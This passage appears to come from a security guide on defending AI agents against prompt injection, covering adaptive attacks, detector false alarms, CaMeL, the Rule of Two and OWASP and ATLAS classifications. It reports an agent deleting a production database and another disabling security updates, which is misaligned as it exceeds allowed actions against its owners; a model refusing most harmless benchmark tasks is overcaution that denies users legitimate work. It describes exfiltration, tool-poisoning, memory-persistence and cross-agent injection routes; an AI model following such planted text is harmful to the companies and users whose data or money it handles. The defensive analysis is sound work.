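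Even small-scale spread makes an attack harder to stop. *INFA-Guard* (2026) found that treating only the agents that started an attack, and leaving the agents they had infected in place, raised the attack success rate by 11% for memory attacks and 30% for attacks through tools, compared with treating both groups. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents can keep running after someone shuts down the agent that supervised them. If the manufacturer suspends its invoice agent after an attack, it also has to find every task the agent has already given to other agents, or one of those agents may still make the fraudulent payment.

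## Which defences work when attackers adapt

A company can defend its agent at several points. It can choose a model that ignores planted instructions, screen text before the model reads it, keep that text away from the model that plans the work, restrict what the tools will do, or ask a person to check the action. Many of these defences do well in their developers' own tests, but some do far worse against an adaptive attack, which is one designed or adjusted to beat a particular defence.

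| Defence | What it prevents | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | The model obeying planted instructions | New attacks resemble those in the training data | Refusals of harmless work, and dependence on the model's developer |
| Injection detector | Recognisable attack text reaching the model | Attack text looks different from ordinary text | False alarms and some delay |
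| Separating the plan from the data | Outside text adding steps to a task | The request and tool descriptions are trustworthy, and a model can plan the task in advance | Fewer completed tasks and more engineering |
| Permission limits | Actions outside the limit, whatever the model decides | Ordinary code enforces the limit, and the limit is narrow enough | An agent that can do less |
| Human approval | Actions that a person recognises as wrong | The person sees accurate details and has time to read them | Staff time and slower work |

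Training and detection both depend on how a model interprets an email, so an attacker can keep rewording it until it gets through. Ordinary code enforces permission limits, so rewording the email does not change what the agent is allowed to do.

### Why fixed tests became misleading

For some time, researchers mostly tested defences with AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent does office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while reading material containing planted instructions. Its standard attacks use fixed text. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that these attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, so AgentDojo's 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest.

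Even new scores on these tasks are hard to interpret. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a version of the benchmark without attacks, and the model refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. They suspect that it associates the setting with attacks. A low attack success rate on this benchmark may therefore be partly due to the model recognising the test.

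Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed how misleading fixed attacks can be. They took 12 published defences, ten of them aimed mainly at prompt injection and two at jailbreaking, and chose the attack method they thought most likely to beat each one. All the methods follow the same loop:

1. Propose some attack texts.
2. Run them against the defended system and score the results.
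3. Keep the most promising texts.
4. Use what they reveal to write the next batch.

Software can run this loop, for example by having a model rewrite earlier attempts, or people can run it by hand. The researchers used both methods, recruiting more than 500 people through a competition with $20,000 in prizes. The table shows how eight of the defences performed against automated attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
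|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text to help the model separate trusted from untrusted parts | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
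| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The human competitors, taken together, beat every challenge, while automated search succeeded in 69% of cases on the subset that both attempted.

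These percentages count attacks that worked after repeated attempts, so they don't mean that nine in ten malicious emails get through. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for the detectors, access to the confidence score, which a real attacker may not have. They tested whether each defence could fail, but did not measure the resources an attack would need. Five of the researchers had also helped design CaMeL, a competing kind of defence that the study did not test. The results from human attackers are harder to dismiss, because the competitors succeeded with only limited information about the systems.

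Training may still help if it generates new attacks along the way. Nasr and colleagues point out that this approach gave meaningful protection in image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed. Some developers now train language models in a similar way. Kurakin and colleagues describe GPT-Red, in which an attacking model plays against the defending model to make the defender more robust.

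### Why most of a detector's alerts can be wrong

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary messages, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one item in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 99% of malicious items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. For a million items, the numbers are:

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Items received | 100 | 999,900 |
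| Items flagged | 99 | 9,999 |

About 1% of the alerts are correct (99 ÷ (99 + 9,999)). If the accounts-payable agent read 500 emails a day, the finance team would get about five false alarms a day and one correct alert every 20 days. After a few weeks, the clerk who reviews the alerts would probably expect the next one to be false.

Catching the last 1% of attacks would barely change the share of alerts that are correct. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. When attackers adapt, the share falls further because the detector catches fewer attacks but raises just as many false alarms. If it caught only one attack in ten, about one alert in a thousand would be correct.

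Some attacks also contain nothing a detector can recognise. Karunanidhi's screening system caught most planted instructions in one test, but none of his 360 plainly worded false memories.

Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which make up much of what researchers have found on the open web, but combining several detectors did not stop their adaptive attacks. The company also has to decide how to respond to an alert. Deleting every flagged email would lose about a hundred real messages for each attack it stopped. Holding any payment based on a flagged email until someone has checked it would be much less disruptive.

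### The 2026 public competition

In the most recent large public competition with detailed published results, people attacked AI agents and could keep revising their attacks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with several AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, worked on the resulting paper.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply. In one scenario, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about a critical contract deadline as read and omit it from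 its summary for the user.

The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since released newer models, so the ranking is out of date. The attackers had the unusual advantages of seeing the conversation before the attack and knowing exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn with the agent.

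In another respect, the headline rates are too low, because they exclude harmful actions that the agent revealed in its reply. An agent that pays a fraudster harms the company even if it mentions the payment afterwards. Including these cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its headline rate.

The researchers reran a selection of successful attacks on every model. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. An attack that beats a robust model may therefore work on many others. Buyers also can't judge a model's resistance from its general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi.

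### What a single success rate leaves out

Even a low success rate adds up over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%, as in the earlier example of an attacker who sends a hundred emails. With p = 0.1%, it is still about 10%.

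Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off. In the competition, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, an average of about 320 per scenario. With a success rate of 0.5%, the formula predicts at least one success in about 80% of the scenarios, but attackers succeeded in only 13 of the 37 (35%). Their successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, so an average can hide the difference between an agent that fails repeatedly and one that rarely fails.

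The choice of attacks affects the measured success rate just as much. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an earlier competition with 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, of which just over 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. The organisers then built a benchmark from the data, and its attack success rate was close to 100% for every agent they tested.

### System cards and stronger attackers

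Developers now report prompt injection tests in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Kurakin and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, cite the company's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon and say that attacks from the Gray Swan competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also lists outside tests by Gray Swan, including its prompt injection arena and a public bug bounty.

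The figure of less than 1% comes from attacks that people wrote for other models. Kurakin and colleagues built 100 scenarios to test an attacker who could adapt to the new model. In each scenario, an agent does an ordinary task and the last tool result contains the attacker's text. The attacker had to make the agent call an unrelated tool with exactly the right inputs, for instance to record a blood pressure reading when its task was to book a tutor.

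Most of the target actions were deliberately harmless. A model may refuse to steal a password because it recognises theft, but still follow a planted instruction that looks innocent. Harmless actions therefore test whether the model respects the user's instructions, and an attacker may be able to combine several of them into something damaging. The results may still overstate the danger for actions that a model easily recognises as harmful.

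The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could see each other's best attempts. Together they could try up to 320 texts per scenario. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt when Gemini 4 Argon was the attacking model.

| Target model | After 150 attempts | After up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
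| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Attackers broke Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in the test, in about a third of the scenarios. They did somewhat better late in the search than a constant chance of success per attempt would predict. If they had broken 13% of the scenarios after 150 attempts, a constant chance would give about 26% after 320, compared with the actual 34%. With only 100 scenarios, the difference could be luck, but it is consistent with attackers learning from their failures.

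Learning from successes helped the attackers more clearly. In a test against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon's agents started with no list of known strategies. When they could add each new success to a shared list and use it in later scenarios, the target's resistance after 150 attempts was 5%, compared with 35% when they could not.

The researchers switched off Google's protections around its models for these tests, so the results describe the models and not Google's products. In a smaller comparison with those protections on, their method succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 25 attempts at each. A company can learn little about its own agent from a system card's figure of "less than 1%" unless it knows how many attempts each attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt, and which protections were on.

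### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts from the assumption that outside text may fool any model that reads it. It therefore has one model plan the task without seeing that text, and another read the text without access to tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues and *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension, describe how it works. For the accounts-payable agent, it would go like this:

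1. **Planning.** The planning model receives the company's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails or invoices. It writes a short program: open the invoice, extract the supplier number and the amount, find the matching order, and prepare the payment.
2. **Execution.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores each result as a value in the program without showing it to the planning model.
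3. **Reading.** When the program needs to extract the amount from the invoice, a second model reads the text. This "quarantined" model has no tools and can only return an answer, which the interpreter stores as another value.
4. **Labelling.** The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. It carries this information over to new values, so an amount from a stranger's invoice remains marked as coming from that invoice.
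5. **Checking.** Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tool, the inputs and their labels against the company's policies. It then allows or refuses the call.

If the invoice contains an instruction to email the supplier list to a stranger, the program won't do it, because it has no step for sending email. The attacker could still put a false account number in the invoice. If the program pays whatever account is listed there, separating the models does not help, and the company needs a policy of accepting account numbers only from its own supplier records.

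An attacker may also influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. If the program holds any invoice whose email mentions a disputed delivery, a supplier can avoid the hold by not mentioning the dispute. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. Outside text can affect which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it cannot add new branches.

CaMeL also assumes that the tool descriptions its planning model receives are trustworthy, so a poisoned description could still corrupt the plan. Karunanidhi adds that CaMeL doesn't address false information that the agent treats as true, since such information can cause harm without changing the plan.

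### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

CaMeL does very well on security benchmarks, but reports differ on how well it completes ordinary tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival system, also found that none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

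The SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL to their test and had an interest in the outcome of the comparison. But other results also show that agents complete substantially fewer tasks with CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial tasks that an orchestrator agent distributes among four specialist agents. Giving each agent its own CaMeL protection lowered the task completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

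Part of the drawback is that CaMeL's planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing it, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and work out its format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add each tool's output format to that tool's description. A company would have to do the same for each of its tools, and again whenever a supplier changed the format.

Planning is harder still for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the plan must cover many possible screens. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. CaMeL suits an invoice process that follows the same steps every day much better than an open-ended request to sort out a supplier dispute.

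Other defences that restrict an agent's actions have similar drawbacks. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences of various kinds and found none that combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. Some of those that restricted actions cost up to three times as much to run as an unprotected agent, and others refused so early that the agent could not do complex tasks.

Protecting each agent separately also leaves a gap, because one agent can pass a planted instruction to another. In one experiment, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An instruction planted in the applicant database did not change the plans of the orchestrator or the database agent. But the orchestrator copied the summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the request as trusted and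 added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

The researchers closed the gap by having agents send each other instructions and data separately. In a version of AgentDojo for multiple agents, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate protection and 0.0% with this fix. The fix lowered task completion on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

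These security results deserve some caution, since even unprotected GPT-5.5 had an attack success rate of 0%. The researchers say this may reflect the attacks in the benchmark and does not show immunity to adaptive ones. CaMeL's design is a better argument for it, because a more persuasive email cannot add a step to a plan if the planning model never reads it. An adaptive attacker would have to find a flaw in the interpreter or the policies, or a harmful result that the existing plan allows.

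### Permission limits and the Rule of Two

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is a simpler restriction that needs no special architecture. It says that within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

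If a task requires all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the company needs another reliable way to check them.

The accounts-payable agent has all three properties, because it reads strangers' emails, has access to suppliers' bank details and prepares payments. Under the rule, the company could keep the clerk who releases the payment queue. It could also remove one of the properties, such as by letting the agent read invoices and compare them with orders but not prepare payments. Someone would then have to enter each payment by hand, which is much of the work the company wanted to automate.

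The rule resembles Willison's test for data theft, but it covers agents that can change something as well as agents that can send data out. A manager who has a list of an agent's inputs and tools can apply it before anyone has found a specific attack. The rule doesn't depend on the attack's wording, so an attacker can't get around it by rewording an email.

An agent with only two of the properties can still do damage. If an agent reads public web pages and posts on the company's social media account, a planted instruction could make it publish something false, even if it has no private data. The rule also depends on a correct inventory, and a company could easily overlook the parts of its database that suppliers wrote. Stored memory can get around the one-session limit if the agent reads a stranger's email in one session and acts on a note about it in the next.

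The rule is also too coarse for judging individual actions, so an agent with permission to pay suppliers may still pay the wrong one. Narrower limits in the tools help. For example, a payment tool can look up the supplier's bank account itself and reject any invoice without a purchase order. Each limit prevents a specific loss, but developers have to anticipate that loss, and someone has to maintain the limit as the company's processes change.

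### When human approval helps

The Rule of Two and many companies' own procedures both fall back on human approval. Approval works best when the approver can check the action against something the attacker does not control, as when a clerk calls a supplier on the number already on file.

Attackers in the competition produced thousands of harmful actions with normal-looking replies, so checking the agent's final reply is not enough. The agent's log of tool calls would contain the evidence, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Approval therefore has to come before the action, and the approval request has to show the details that matter.

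The base-rate problem affects people too. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, a clerk who approves everything will be right 99.99% of the time and may have little reason to read each request closely. The company could use ordinary code to release payments that match an order and go to an established account, and send the clerk only payments that involve new accounts or unusual amounts. The clerk would then have fewer requests to read, and a larger share of them would deserve attention.

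### Will models become robust enough on their own?

If models learned to ignore planted instructions almost perfectly, companies could avoid much of the cost of the other defences. There is evidence of progress. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the competition's successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

The strongest evidence for this view comes from Kurakin and colleagues, although they conclude that companies should not rely on model training alone. A more capable model is also a more capable attacker, so a fair test has each model attack itself. With 150 attempts, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted its own attacks in 17% of scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 82%, 3.8 Flash in 73% and Gemini 4 Argon in 87%. In this small sample, defence has improved at least as fast as attack. Argon also resisted every attack by the three weaker Gemini models.

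But attackers don't have to use the same model as their target. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73% of attacks when it was also the attacker, but only 34% when Argon was. Companies often keep a model for months after a better one appears, and they may choose a cheap one for routine work such as invoices. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash resisted at most 9% of the attacks by any of the Gemini models, so progress at one developer does not protect companies that use other developers' models.

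Some people, including David C of the NCSC and Willison, expect some attacks to succeed and want systems designed to limit the damage. Their case is strongest where a single failure would do serious harm, because it is very hard to show by testing that a model is safe enough. Suppose a company wants an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts to have at most a 1% chance of success. Each attempt can then have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need roughly 300,000 attempts with no successes, which is more than the total number made against 13 models in the 2026 competition. Even then, the results would be little evidence of how the model would handle a new method of attack. By contrast, a developer can read the code of a payment tool and confirm that it never accepts an account number from the model.

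Three kinds of evidence could change this assessment:

- **Attacks on older models.** If models that companies have used for a year still resisted the newest attackers, the delay in upgrading would matter less.
- **Larger budgets.** Argon's resistance fell from 87% to 66% as the attempts roughly doubled. If a future model's resistance levelled off near 100% as attackers spent more, persistence would no longer pay.
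- **Tasks that depend on outside text.** Tests would have to show that a model can act on legitimate information from suppliers and still reject a false change of bank details.

Results of this kind would need to come from testers who don't sell the model and who state the attack budget. The case for separation also depends on how many of a company's real tasks an agent can finish under CaMeL's restrictions, and whether the loss in completed tasks keeps shrinking as models get better at planning. There is not yet evidence on either.

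For now, the evidence favours assuming that an agent could be compromised, and designing the system to limit the damage, wherever the agent can move money, release confidential data or delete records. A more robust model still helps because it leaves fewer attacks for the other controls to stop.

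## When an attack belongs to a new class

A company that has chosen controls for its agent will keep hearing about attacks with unfamiliar names. Some need a new control, and others are known attacks used against a different product. The name rarely shows which, because it may refer to a general method, a flaw in one product or a single event.

### One attack described in five ways

EchoLeak, in which an outsider's email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data, can illustrate five terms that people tend to run together.

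| Term | Meaning | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Attack class | A group of attacks that exploit the same weakness by the same kind of route, and so call for the same kind of control | Indirect prompt injection |
| Technique | A particular way of carrying out one step of an attack | Putting stolen data in the web address of an image |
| Product vulnerability | A flaw in a specific product, which its maker can fix | CVE-2025-32711 in Microsoft 365 Copilot |
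| Incident | An event that affects a real organisation | None known, though the theft of a customer's files by this method would have been one |
| Business risk | A loss the organisation could suffer | A competitor learns the terms of a confidential contract |

Microsoft has fixed the EchoLeak vulnerability, but any other agent that reads strangers' email may have the same weakness. A company that recorded EchoLeak only as a vulnerability, and not as an example of a new class of attack, could treat the matter as closed after the fix and never check its own invoice agent.

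People also use "incident" loosely. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events and records separately whether each one harmed a real party. It lists EchoLeak as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer. In July 2025, by contrast, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a production database, which was a real loss even though no attacker was involved.

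Of the 487 records, 285 came from research demonstrations or from researchers reporting flaws to vendors, and only 5 of those involved harm to a real party. The other 202 were attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, and 179 of those involved such harm. A headline count of 487 "agent incidents" would therefore include 303 cases with no documented harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that these proportions depend on how events come to light, so they can't show how often agents fail.

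### What the main lists classify

The best-known public classifications sort different things, so a company can't match their entries one for one.

| Classification | What it sorts | Example of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (December 2025) | Serious risks when a model acts through tools and memory | Agent goal hijack |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (August 2026) | Serious risks when a model is one component of an application | Improper output handling |
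| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' aims and methods | AI agent context poisoning |
| NIST's adversarial machine-learning taxonomy | Attacks on machine learning in general | Data poisoning |
| Five Eyes guidance (May 2026) | Sources of risk in an organisation's use of agents | Accountability risks |

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), one of OWASP's two AI lists covers the model as a component and the other covers it as an actor, and a company with agents needs both.

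The 2026 LLM list starts with prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the rest as supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use that can run up costs), misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling.

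Practitioners' votes made up three-quarters of the ranking's weight, and data on 7,714 incidents made up the rest. On the incident data alone, prompt injection would have missed the top ten. OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), attributes this to teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if prompt injection did less harm than practitioners believe. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases, which mainly record flaws in particular products, so a weakness that all language models share may be hard to find there.

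MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, and now updates it every month. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes ATLAS tactics as the "why" of an attack and techniques as the "how". If an attacker made the accounts-payable agent leak bank details through the tax-number lookup, the tactic would be exfiltration, or getting data out, and the technique would be "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation".

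NIST's taxonomy is broader and includes attacks on systems that have no tools. It classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The three memory-poisoning studies, which involved very different attackers, showed that these distinctions matter for agents too.

The Five Eyes guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, is written for organisations that build or use agents. It has five categories:

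- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its task requires.
- **Design and configuration:** the organisation sets the agent up insecurely, for example by checking permissions only at start-up.
- **Behaviour:** the agent acts in unexpected or harmful ways.
- **Structural:** problems arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside components.
- **Accountability:** nobody can reconstruct why an agent did something or who was responsible.

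These categories are not attack classes. The behaviour category includes prompt injection, but also an agent that disables security updates because its task is to keep a system running. Prompt injection calls for protection against outsiders, while the agent that disables updates needs a better statement of its task.

None of the lists is complete. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to agents. OWASP's agentic security work scored highest, with at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of the threats, but it offered direct and specific mitigations for only 14.5%. These percentages depend on which threats the researchers chose to count. Even so, a company that addresses every entry in a top-ten list shouldn't assume it has covered every threat.

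### Causes and consequences in OWASP's agentic list

OWASP (2025) reports that more than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed to the agentic list. The descriptions below draw on TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) and on the definitions in Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The last column is an interpretation and does not come from OWASP.

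| Entry | What it covers | Mainly a cause or a consequence? |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | An attacker changes the agent's objectives or decisions | Consequence |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe way | Consequence |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent reuses, extends or leaks access it has received | Both |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Outside tools, prompts or agents are malicious or compromised | Cause |
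| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Consequence |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Planted content affects the agent's later behaviour | Cause |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents accept messages without proper checks | Cause |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through several agents | Consequence |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | People trust an agent too much and make harmful decisions | Both |
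| ASI10 Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent acts harmfully while appearing legitimate | Consequence |

The attack through the tax-number service, whose poisoned description diverts large payments, has one starting point but can fall under four entries. The harmful text comes from a supplier (ASI04), it changes the agent's goal (ASI01), and the agent misuses the payment tool (ASI02). If the finance clerk trusts the agent's summary and releases the money, ASI09 also applies.

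Real cases overlap in the same way. Kumar and colleagues assigned OWASP's agentic codes to 451 of their records, for a total of 964 codes, or 2.14 per record. Of those records, 350 had more than one. Some assignments came from automatic rules, so another team might get a different average.

OWASP is open about the overlap between its categories. According to TechRepublic, it describes a chain in which goal hijack leads to tool misuse, then to cascading failures, and finally to people trusting the result. The overlap is reasonable in a list of what busy teams should worry about, but it makes the list less useful for finding a missing control. For example, OWASP's definition of cascading failures covers both faults that start with a model's own mistake and faults that start with poisoned memory, which a company would prevent in different ways.

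A company can avoid most of the confusion by recording causes and consequences in separate fields. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) similarly separates the part of the system affected, the boundary where information or authority passes between parties, and the security property that fails. For the payment example, these would be the agent's tools, the boundary between the agent and the outside service, and the integrity of the agent's actions. An analyst could then count the attacks that came through outside services without also counting every misdirected payment.

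### ATLAS's maturity levels

ATLAS also shows how much evidence there is that a technique works. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of "technique maturity":

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a demonstration, or in an exercise by friendly testers, on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

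By these definitions, the SEAL attack on researchers' own test agents would count as feasible, EchoLeak as demonstrated, and the malicious skills of the ClawHavoc campaign as realized. MITRE's own ratings may differ because it rates techniques, not individual attacks. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the ATLAS website by maturity to tell emerging threats from mature ones.

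Filtering by maturity helps a small team decide what to read first, but a technique's maturity doesn't show how much risk it poses to a particular agent. A realized technique that targets stored memory can't affect an agent that has none. A merely feasible technique that requires only an email may deserve attention sooner than a realized one that requires access to the company's servers.

"Realized" also has different meanings in ATLAS and in Kumar and colleagues' registry. In ATLAS it means that a threat actor used the technique, while in the registry it means that someone suffered harm. The registry contains 110 attacks or attempts in the wild, 18 of which caused no documented harm. Those 18 could count as realized in ATLAS but not in the registry. The Replit deletion counts as realized in the registry but not in ATLAS, because a real party lost data but no threat actor took part.

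### A practical test for novelty

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources, many of which use different names for similar methods. It counts two attacks as separate if the mechanism or the part of the system under attack is materially different, or if another difference, such as in access, delivery or timing, makes the process different. A new name, different wording, another target model or another kind of damage is not enough. The paper sorts the resulting 284 attacks into eight classes.

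A company needs a rule that tells it when to change its defences. A reasonable one is to create a class when the weakness or route is different enough that existing controls or tests miss the attack. The difference has to be the reason for the miss, since a badly written filter will also miss attacks of exactly the kind it was meant to stop. In practice, a security team could work through four steps:

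1. Describe the attack without using its name: the weakness, how the attacker's content reaches the agent, and what the agent then does.
2. Find the closest existing class and list its controls and tests.
3. Try a harmless version of the attack against them.
4. If they miss it, ask whether a better version of the same control, at the same point in the system, would have caught it.

If the answer to the last question is yes, the team has found a new technique in a known class. It should repair the control and add the technique to its tests. If it is no, the company needs a different control, and assigning the attack to a new class will make that need visible.

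OWASP's 2025 LLM list had an entry for leaks of the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition widened this entry to "hidden context exposure", which also covers tool descriptions and retrieved policy documents. Leaked tool descriptions didn't need a separate class because the same precaution works for all of this hidden text: developers should keep secrets out of it and assume that users can discover it.

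### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Researchers at the security company Radware discovered ShadowLeak and its successor, ZombieAgent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. ShadowLeak targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that can search a user's connected accounts. A single email with hidden instructions could make the agent collect data from the user's Gmail inbox and send it out in a web address. The request to that address came from OpenAI's servers.

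The email was an ordinary indirect prompt injection, so a company that already has that class doesn't need a new one for it. The theft of the data is harder to classify. The data left from the provider's servers, so if the company relied on monitoring its own network, even a perfect monitor would have missed it. Under the fourth step, this kind of theft belongs in its own class. It also requires different controls, because the company has to limit which accounts employees connect and depend on the provider to restrict where the agent can send data.

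OpenAI would classify this attack differently because it controls the servers. For OpenAI, this was a known kind of leak at a point where it could add a filter. Under this rule, an attack's class depends on what an organisation can control, so a provider and its customer may reasonably keep different lists.

OpenAI responded to ShadowLeak by preventing ChatGPT from changing web addresses, so it could no longer add stolen data to them. ZombieAgent got around this by using only addresses that the attacker had prepared. Radware's Zvika Babo reported ZombieAgent in September 2025, OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, and Radware published the details on 8 January 2026.

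Despite the new name, this part of ZombieAgent was a new technique in a known class. A better control at the same point could have blocked it, for example by restricting which sites the agent may contact after reading a stranger's email, no matter who wrote the web address. The first fix had blocked only ShadowLeak's method and left the route open. A customer who retested with the original ShadowLeak email would have seen the attack fail and might have concluded that the problem was solved.

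Babo also demonstrated, under the same name, that an attacker could keep stealing data from the user's later conversations and that the attack could spread to further victims. The company should record the persistence under memory poisoning and the spread under attacks that pass between users or agents. A single entry called "ZombieAgent" would hide the fact that each part needs its own control. Readers could also confuse it with Zombie Agents, the earlier laboratory attack on agent memory.

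### Tool poisoning and memory poisoning

Suppose the manufacturer has one class for indirect prompt injection, a filter that screens incoming emails, and a test that plants instructions in invoices. Neither the filter nor the test would catch a poisoned tool description, because it enters the context with the list of tools. Improving the email filter would not help. The manufacturer has to review descriptions before connecting a tool, so the attack belongs to a new class under the fourth step.

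Poisoned tool output is closer to an email. The agent reads it during a task, so a filter that covers everything the agent reads might catch it. Truong-Le and colleagues likewise treat instructions in web pages, emails, documents and tool outputs as potentially the same mechanism. The usual definition of tool poisoning includes both descriptions and output, so the term covers two problems that the rule would separate. A company can keep the term if it lists the controls for each problem separately.

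A tool that changes after approval needs a further distinction, because the first review can't catch a later change. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, describes this kind of change as having no OWASP equivalent, although its table places it under OWASP's supply-chain entries. Both descriptions make some sense, because the entries are broad enough to include the change, but a company could consider them dealt with after vetting each supplier once.

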